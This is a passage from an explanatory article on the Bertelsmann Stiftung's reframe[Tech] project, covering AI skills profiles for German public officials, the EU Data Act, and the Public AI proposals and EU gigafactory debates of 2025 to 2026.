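The three roles can conflict. An authority that has paid for a system and depends on it has a reason to overlook faults that it would object to in a company's product. Gundlach and Hullin warned against leaving critical infrastructure and sensitive decisions to a few central actors, "whether private or state-owned". Decentralised infrastructure would spread that power, but they did not explain how the state should supervise its own systems.

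They also said least about the state as an investor. The strategy names no sums, programmes or funding rules, although studies from the previous two years had shown how much such rules matter. Gundlach and Hullin criticised budget cuts in the welfare sector and argued that its organisations should employ their own digital experts. They did not mention the Tech-Fellowship.

reframe[Tech] produced a white paper and a study from 2025 on simplifying the EU's AI rules. The white paper examines how to make the rules more practical without weakening basic rights. The European Commission made its own proposal, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. The project's work on infrastructure led to its later proposals for Public AI.

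### Which officials need which AI skills

The project's most practical work for administrations began before the new strategy. *Orientierung im Kompetenzdschungel* ("Finding your way in the skills jungle"; Catakli and Puntschuh, 2023) describes the skills officials need to deal with AI. It draws on existing research and three workshops held between August 2022 and June 2023. Its framework sorts 21 skills into seven groups. Most of the skills are non-technical, such as explaining a system's results, recognising ethical questions and noticing one's own errors of judgement.

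The emphasis has a legal basis in Germany, where the law seldom allows authorities to automate a decision fully, so officials have to check a system's recommendations and answer for the outcome. The foundation's preface cites the Dutch child benefits scandal as a warning. The Dutch authority used an automated risk check that treated nationality as a risk factor, and many families who depended on state support faced enormous repayment demands.

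Each skill has four levels, with examples of what a person can do at each. In "optimising processes with AI", a beginner can name the problem the system is meant to help solve, and an expert can redesign processes outside their own authority. A person needs to meet only one of the examples to reach a level, which makes the framework easy to apply but the levels rough.

Public authorities rarely advertised for AI skills at the time. *Kompetenzen für den KI-Einsatz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, an analysis of 62,028 German public-sector job advertisements from July to November 2023, found the term "artificial intelligence" in only 565, or 0.91 percent. Job advertisements only reflect what employers want from new staff, however, and much of the need for these skills was among existing staff.

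Officials told the project that the framework gave a good overview but was rather complex. They found its two fictional employees easier to grasp. Fischer (2025), in *Orientierung im Kompetenzdschungel 2.0*, therefore presents seven such "personas": a user, a general manager, an IT manager, a policy officer, a change manager, an AI manager and a product owner, who is responsible for meeting a software project's goals. Participants developed them in two workshops, one with 14 people and the other with 18. They then gave each skill zero to three points for its importance to a role, and the eight skills with the most points became that role's profile. Participants in a third workshop commented on the results.

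The user is Franziska, a 43-year-old case officer who works on infection control in a public health department. She writes documents with AI, checks the results and reports mistakes to her manager. She worries that AI will take over routine tasks she enjoys and that nobody will value her feedback. Her most important skills are using AI systems and knowing her own field. With a profile like this, a training department can plan a course for case officers without teaching everyone all 21 skills.

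Matthias Ziegler of Humboldt University in Berlin and his team also interviewed employees, three for each of four roles, about how they used these skills. One user didn't assess information from AI because they believed the AI selected only suitable information. They also thought that AI draws only on existing data and generates nothing new. Fischer lists these answers as examples of the skills in practice, but they look more like reasons for training. A language model can make up a claim that appears nowhere in its data, and a user who doesn't expect this has little reason to check.

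Three people are too few to show how common such beliefs are, and Fischer offers the profiles as material for others to develop, not as a tested method. There is also little evidence of how widely authorities use the guides. Catakli (2025) presented the research in *KI-Essentials für die kommunale Verwaltung*, as part of a series for municipal staff in Baden-Württemberg, but she co-wrote the first guide, so this is not evidence of independent uptake.

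Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that provide or use AI systems, including public authorities, to make sure their staff know enough about those systems. It leaves the content and form of training open, but the Federal Network Agency, a German regulator, has advised employers to take each person's role into account. Fischer's profiles fit this approach. Some cities, states and federal authorities have started training programmes.

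### The Data Act and the AI register

In March 2026 the project published a guide to another EU law, the Data Act. *EU Data Act in der kommunalen Praxis* (Ludwig, 2026) covers the legal framework for municipalities that want to use data from outside their own administration. The act gives people and companies access to the data collected by their connected products, such as cars and machines. It also allows public bodies to demand data from companies in cases of exceptional need. During a flood, for example, a town might request data that it cannot get in time by other means. The foundation presents the law as helping municipalities stay able to act in planning and in crises.

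The state was working on the same subject. The federal research institute BBSR had already published a guide to data skills, *Datenkompetenz in kommunalen Verwaltungen* (2024). According to MyBusinessFuture's *Data Act Implementation Act* (2026), the Bundestag passed the law that implements the Data Act in Germany on 26 March 2026 and puts the Federal Network Agency in charge of enforcing it. The agency then held information events, including one in Bonn in July, where Paschke's *Einführung in den Data Act* (2026) explained the law and its effects on companies.

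In 2022 the project promised to campaign for a register of the state's AI systems. The 2024 strategy does not mention the register, and none of the ten newest titles on the project's publication list is about it. The team may have pursued the idea elsewhere, but there is no evidence that its campaign led to a register.

A public register was still needed. In 2023 the foundation reported nearly 100 AI projects in use in public administration, 58 pilots and almost 450 research projects, figures it took from the government's answer to a parliamentary question by the Left party. For municipalities, Fischer relied on an association of towns, which counted 143 projects at the end of 2024. A register could give citizens this information without a parliamentary question, and towns could use it to check whether another town had already built a system they were planning.

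## From public-interest applications to Public AI, 2025 to 2026

Until 2023 the project focused mostly on what an application was for and who had helped to make it. From 2025 its papers examined who owns and governs the data, computing power and models that AI applications depend on. They propose an alternative called Public AI, meaning AI infrastructure that is publicly accessible and under public control. Public AI only partly overlaps with public-interest AI. A charity's advice chatbot can serve the public interest while running on a company's closed model, and a publicly owned supercomputer can do work that benefits only a start-up's investors.

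### Looking beneath the applications

The charity in this example can consult its clients and publish its rules, but the company that owns the model sets the price, can change or withdraw the model, and may keep its training data secret. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that the foundation commissioned through reframe[Tech], explains that leading model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic themselves rely on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing power, and that Nvidia dominates the market for the chips. By one estimate cited in the paper, the three cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. By another, AI start-ups pay most of the capital they raise back to these three companies.

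This argument is strongest for applications built on large language models and weaker for the project's own earlier examples. KitaMatch does not use AI, a receipt scanner needs only modest text recognition, and the addiction clinic's assistant would have learned from the clinic's own records. Sieker and colleagues cite a survey of 750 French AI start-ups in which conventional machine learning was the most common technique, at 28 percent, compared with 15 percent for generative AI. They nevertheless concentrate on generative AI, where the costs are highest and the fewest companies can compete.

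Gundlach's working criteria of social purpose, transparency and limits on environmental harm reappear in the white paper. Her rule against putting profit first does not, since companies can take part if they share what they make. The biggest change is in participation. Gundlach wanted parents and welfare staff to help design particular software, whereas Public AI gives the public a say mainly through the institutions that fund or oversee infrastructure.

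Sieker and colleagues set applications aside because applications depend on the layers below. They list support for applications among "additional measures". This is a loss for the welfare organisations, because a free public model would not have supplied the developers, money and staff time that their ideas lacked.

### Six degrees of publicness

The white paper came out on 20 May 2025. Felix Sieker of the reframe[Tech] team wrote it with Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European think tank that supported the work, Lea Gimpel of the Digital Public Goods Alliance and Cailean Osborne of the Oxford Internet Institute. They define Public AI infrastructure by three characteristics:

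- public attributes: anyone can use it, thanks to open licences and standards, and outsiders can inspect it
- public functions: it supports goals such as sharing knowledge or taking part in civic life, and fills gaps that the market leaves
- public control: the public oversees, funds or produces it

Sieker and colleagues argue that the state must be able to "orchestrate" companies, universities and civil society so that their work serves public goals, but does not have to own the infrastructure. Their position falls between two American proposals from 2024. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator wanted publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, plus utility-style regulation of the large AI companies. The Mozilla Foundation wanted to prevent either Big Tech or governments from deciding AI's future alone, and warned against relying too heavily on public money. Sieker and colleagues object that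 Mozilla offers no concrete way out of the existing dependence on companies. But Mozilla's warning also applies to their own plan, and Gundlach and Hullin had raised a similar concern in 2024 about concentrating power in state hands.

Hardly any existing system fully has all three characteristics. The paper therefore grades systems on a six-level "gradient of publicness", which policymakers can use to see what would make a system more public.

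| Level | What it covers | Example | Public control, as the authors rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components that companies share openly | PyTorch, a software library from Meta | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Commercial platforms with open access and a public purpose | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data | Low |
| 3 | Public computing infrastructure | The EU's AI factories | Moderate to high |
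| 4 | Publicly provided components such as datasets | Mozilla's Common Voice | High |
| 5 | Complete open systems that run on commercial computing power | OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI | Low, at least over computing |
| 6 | Complete public systems | Alia, a Spanish language model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Moderate to high |

A system can rank higher even if the public has less control over it. The paper places OLMo above Common Voice for this reason, valuing a complete system more than separate parts. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that public control is the minimum condition for calling infrastructure public. A grade can also change from one version of a model to the next. The Allen Institute trained the OLMo in the example on Google's computers, but it had trained an earlier one on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. The paper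 describes systems at the top level as free from commercial dependencies, but a public supercomputer still needs chips, and the paper itself says that Nvidia nearly monopolises the market for them.

The gradient is more useful for showing why an "open" model may not be public. Many companies release a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, but not the data. Others can then adapt the model but cannot fully check how it was made. The white paper praises the Chinese company DeepSeek for combining commercial goals with openness. The press release for the same paper, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI as a democratic alternative to the concentration of private power*, includes DeepSeek among the companies whose power is the problem. Both descriptions can be right, since DeepSeek's models are open to use but the public has no say in them.

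Sieker and colleagues want the public to exercise control through collective decision-making and accountability, but they do not choose a procedure. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites their paper where it recommends citizen assemblies, public oversight boards and participatory design. Any of these would bring back some of the participation that Gundlach had asked for.

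The project's team also discussed democratic control with people from outside Germany. At RightsCon 2025, a conference on human rights and technology in Taipei, they joined activists, researchers and decision-makers. reframe[Tech]'s report from RightsCon lists the Public AI stack, sustainable digital infrastructure and collective action among the themes. The team also hosted Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, at the foundation's Berlin office to talk about plurality, technology and democracy, and to learn from Taiwan's approach. reframe[Tech]'s note on the visit treats public-interest technology and digital public infrastructure as interchangeable: "no matter how you call it: we need more of it". This works as a slogan, but a government choosing between funding a charity's software and funding a data centre needs to distinguish the two.

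### Computing power, data and models

Sieker and colleagues recommend guaranteeing enough time on public supercomputers for fully open-source AI projects, meaning those whose developers release the training data, code and documentation along with the weights. They also recommend giving universities more computing power and coordinating facilities better across European countries. They want governments to find out which projects need computing power, and how much, before building anything large. Governments should also attach conditions to the use of public machines, such as publishing the results openly.

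Data pose a different problem, because a company can take an open dataset, profit from it and give nothing back. The paper proposes that public bodies publish some high-quality datasets openly and place more sensitive ones in "data commons", where a trusted institution would manage access under rules that the community concerned helps to set. One of its examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that develops Māori-language datasets and AI tools.

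Their most ambitious proposal is a "capstone model", a permanently open and democratically governed model at or near the AI frontier. Other developers could build on it, and smaller models would serve particular needs, as some already do. AI Singapore's SEA-LION covers eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, and the Catalan government's AINA project supports models in Catalan.

Someone would also have to pay to run the capstone model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) explain in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that publishing an AI model, unlike publishing ordinary software, does not make it usable for everyone. AI models need computing power, further training and oversight, which only a few organisations can provide. A small charity could download a large model for free and still be unable to run it.

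A public institution, or a network of them, would coordinate all this. Sieker and colleagues mention proposals for a British AI corporation modelled on the BBC, a "CERN for AI" and a European company like Airbus, but do not choose between them. They also leave out the economics of deployment, which they say depend on local conditions, so the white paper gives governments a detailed list of things to support but no estimate of the cost.

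### Who would use a gigafactory?

While the white paper was in preparation, the European Commission was planning the largest public investment in this area. It wanted up to five AI gigafactories to train and run frontier models, in addition to 19 AI factories, which are upgraded supercomputers for researchers and smaller companies. Each gigafactory would have the computing power of at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about four times as much as the largest AI factories. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of each gigafactory's capital costs.

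In *Built for Purpose?*, Hess and Sieker (2025) asked who would use these sites. The foundation published the brief in October 2025 with interface, the think tank where Julia Christina Hess works. Hess and Sieker counted the models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a common threshold for very large models. Of 36 such models, American labs had made 28, the French company Mistral had made two, and the other six came from Asia. The count is rough, partly because many Chinese labs do not disclose how much computing power they use, but it shows how few potential customers Europe had.

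In the United States, a leading AI lab often acts as an "anchor customer" whose huge workloads keep a data centre busy. Europe's only such lab was Mistral, and Hess and Sieker called this model "highly improbable" there. They thought it more realistic for the gigafactories to serve many companies, start-ups and researchers with smaller needs. These customers can also use private cloud providers, so the gigafactories would have to offer training, ready-made software and continuing support. Hess and Sieker urged the Commission to require estimates of future workloads and commitments from users before approving a site.

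The finding supports the white paper's view that governments should establish what they need before they buy computing power. But it also raises a problem for the capstone model, because a public lab would face the same shortages of talent, access to data and computing power that Hess and Sieker blame for Europe's weak position. A public programme could become the missing anchor customer, but only if somebody first assembled a team able to train a model of that size.

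The EU still adopted Regulation 2026/150, the legal framework for public support for the gigafactories, at the beginning of 2026. In slides for a talk in March, Hess (2026) quoted from the regulation and added that there was "no agreement on the purpose".

### The European Public AI brief

Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), in *European Public AI*, applied the white paper's ideas to the EU's existing programmes. According to Open Future's *Public AI and Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026), they launched the policy brief in the European Parliament on 13 January, at an event hosted by a liberal and a Green member together with the foundation, Mozilla and others. The brief puts more weight on European sovereignty than the white paper did. It cites an estimate that Europe spends €264 billion a year on cloud and software services, 83 percent of it with American providers. Tarkowski and Sieker want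 Europe to be able to keep critical services working under pressure, but consider it neither realistic nor desirable for Europe to make everything itself.

Tarkowski and Sieker adopt the multi-client model for the gigafactories and add public tasks to it. The sites should store open datasets and models permanently, and should run models for public use as well as train them. They argue that this arrangement suits Public AI because many public-interest applications need little computing power. That is a good reason to admit small users, but it does little to justify building sites with the power of 100,000 chips.

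They want the EU's planned Frontier AI Initiative to commit to open-source development. They now propose a family of "European public foundation models" instead of a single capstone model, and add translation, speech and scientific models. On data, they ask the Commission to confirm that the copyright exceptions for text and data mining cover AI training on material that developers can lawfully access. They also want new "data labs" in the AI factories to look after a European data commons, and the EU to pool data, software and computing power with partners such as the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Brazil and India.

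Tarkowski and Sieker cite many sums, all from programmes that others have already announced. InvestAI, the EU's overall AI investment programme, is supposed to use €50 billion of public money to attract €150 billion from private investors. The Apply AI strategy, for the use of AI in selected sectors, has more than €1 billion. OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project to build open multilingual models, received nearly €40 million, or one five-hundredth of the gigafactory fund. This comparison supports their complaint that the EU has concentrated on hardware. But they don't say how much their own family of models would cost, or which existing budget should be cut to pay for it.

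### The problem of scale

Any public model near the frontier has to compete with companies whose budgets keep growing. In the project's 2024 strategy, the Bertelsmann Stiftung cited an expectation that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together spend $200 billion on new AI investments that year. Their total capital spending in 2025 was about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. For 2026, Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, reported plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, or as much as $740 billion in total. The 2024 figure covers only AI, while the later ones include other capital spending, so comparing them somewhat overstates the growth. Still, the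 four companies planned to spend far more in one year than InvestAI hopes to raise in total from public and private sources.

Both papers reply that Europe should not join this race. Public AI is meant to offer an alternative where companies leave gaps, and a good model for Catalan or for a health authority doesn't have to beat the best commercial one. Sieker and colleagues also hope that research into more efficient methods will lower costs. This answer is convincing for small and specialised models, and the examples from Singapore and Catalonia show that public bodies can support them.

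It is less convincing for the flagship models, which the brief says should be "state of the art" even though matching the strongest commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable. Tarkowski and Sieker point to DeepSeek and K2-Think as evidence that methods such as distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", can produce capable systems with limited resources. But a public lab that relied on distillation would still depend on a frontier developer to train the teacher. The white paper had been more cautious about DeepSeek. It noted that models like DeepSeek's still took a great deal of computing power, and that later analysis contradicted the first impression that DeepSeek had changed the economics of training.

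A public model that stays somewhat behind the frontier could still be good enough for translating letters or summarising files. Authorities and charities would keep buying commercial systems for tasks that only the newest models can do, so they would still depend on their suppliers where those are hardest to replace. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many public services come to need the newest models, which neither paper estimates.

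Outside critics have concentrated on the gigafactories. A publication from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, draws on Hess and Sieker's brief. It warns that if the state supplies the missing demand, public bodies may have to adopt AI to support local companies, whether or not they need it. It adds that taxpayers would bear the risk of outdated equipment, since an asset manager expects the H100 chip to be phased out by 2028, about when the first sites are due to open. This second point takes the plans too literally, because the EU measures the sites' capacity in H100 equivalents and operators could buy newer chips, although those will age too.

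The first warning is harder to answer, and it applies to Public AI as much as to industrial policy. Tarkowski and Sieker accept part of it. They oppose an "AI first" policy and want the EU to identify cases in which AI is not a suitable solution. Officials would still be under pressure to find uses for a gigafactory's idle chips. In September 2026 Tarkowski's own organisation, Open Future, published a sceptical opinion piece, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), with a section on "public money as guaranteed demand".

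There were doubts within the foundation too. Hullin, who had co-written the 2024 strategy, had moved to the foundation's Europe programme by March 2026. In *Why Europe could benefit from the end of the AI hype* (2026), he and his colleague Schwab warned Europe against copying an AI bubble late and subsidising scale and speed. The four companies' plans for 2026 show no sign of the boom ending. But their advice to set priorities first does not depend on a crash, and it is close to what Hess and Sieker had recommended.

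### Other infrastructure, and the project in 2026

The project has made the same case for other technologies. Bertelsmann Stiftung's list of project news (*Projektnachrichten*) includes a report on EuroStack, a proposed "European alternative for digital sovereignty". A report on decentralised social media, published in German in 2025 and in English in 2026, presents these platforms as a counterweight to the few companies whose algorithms determine what people see. It recommends ways to make the platforms better known and more effective.

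The 2024 strategy expired around the beginning of 2026. By then the people who had launched the project no longer led it. reframe[Tech]'s *Team & Contact* page lists Charlotte Freihse and Asena Soydaş as co-leads, with Sieker, Fischer and Staiger among the staff. In April 2026 Sieker wrote about a panel discussion on what Germany could learn from Britain about attracting top AI talent to government, one of the white paper's additional measures. The team published the 73rd issue of its newsletter at the end of that month.

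In late October 2026 the Bertelsmann Stiftung's publication list showed three titles from that year for the project: the Public AI brief, the English report on social media and the Data Act guide for municipalities. The same three had headed the list in March, and the foundation had added none since. It had not announced an end to the project.
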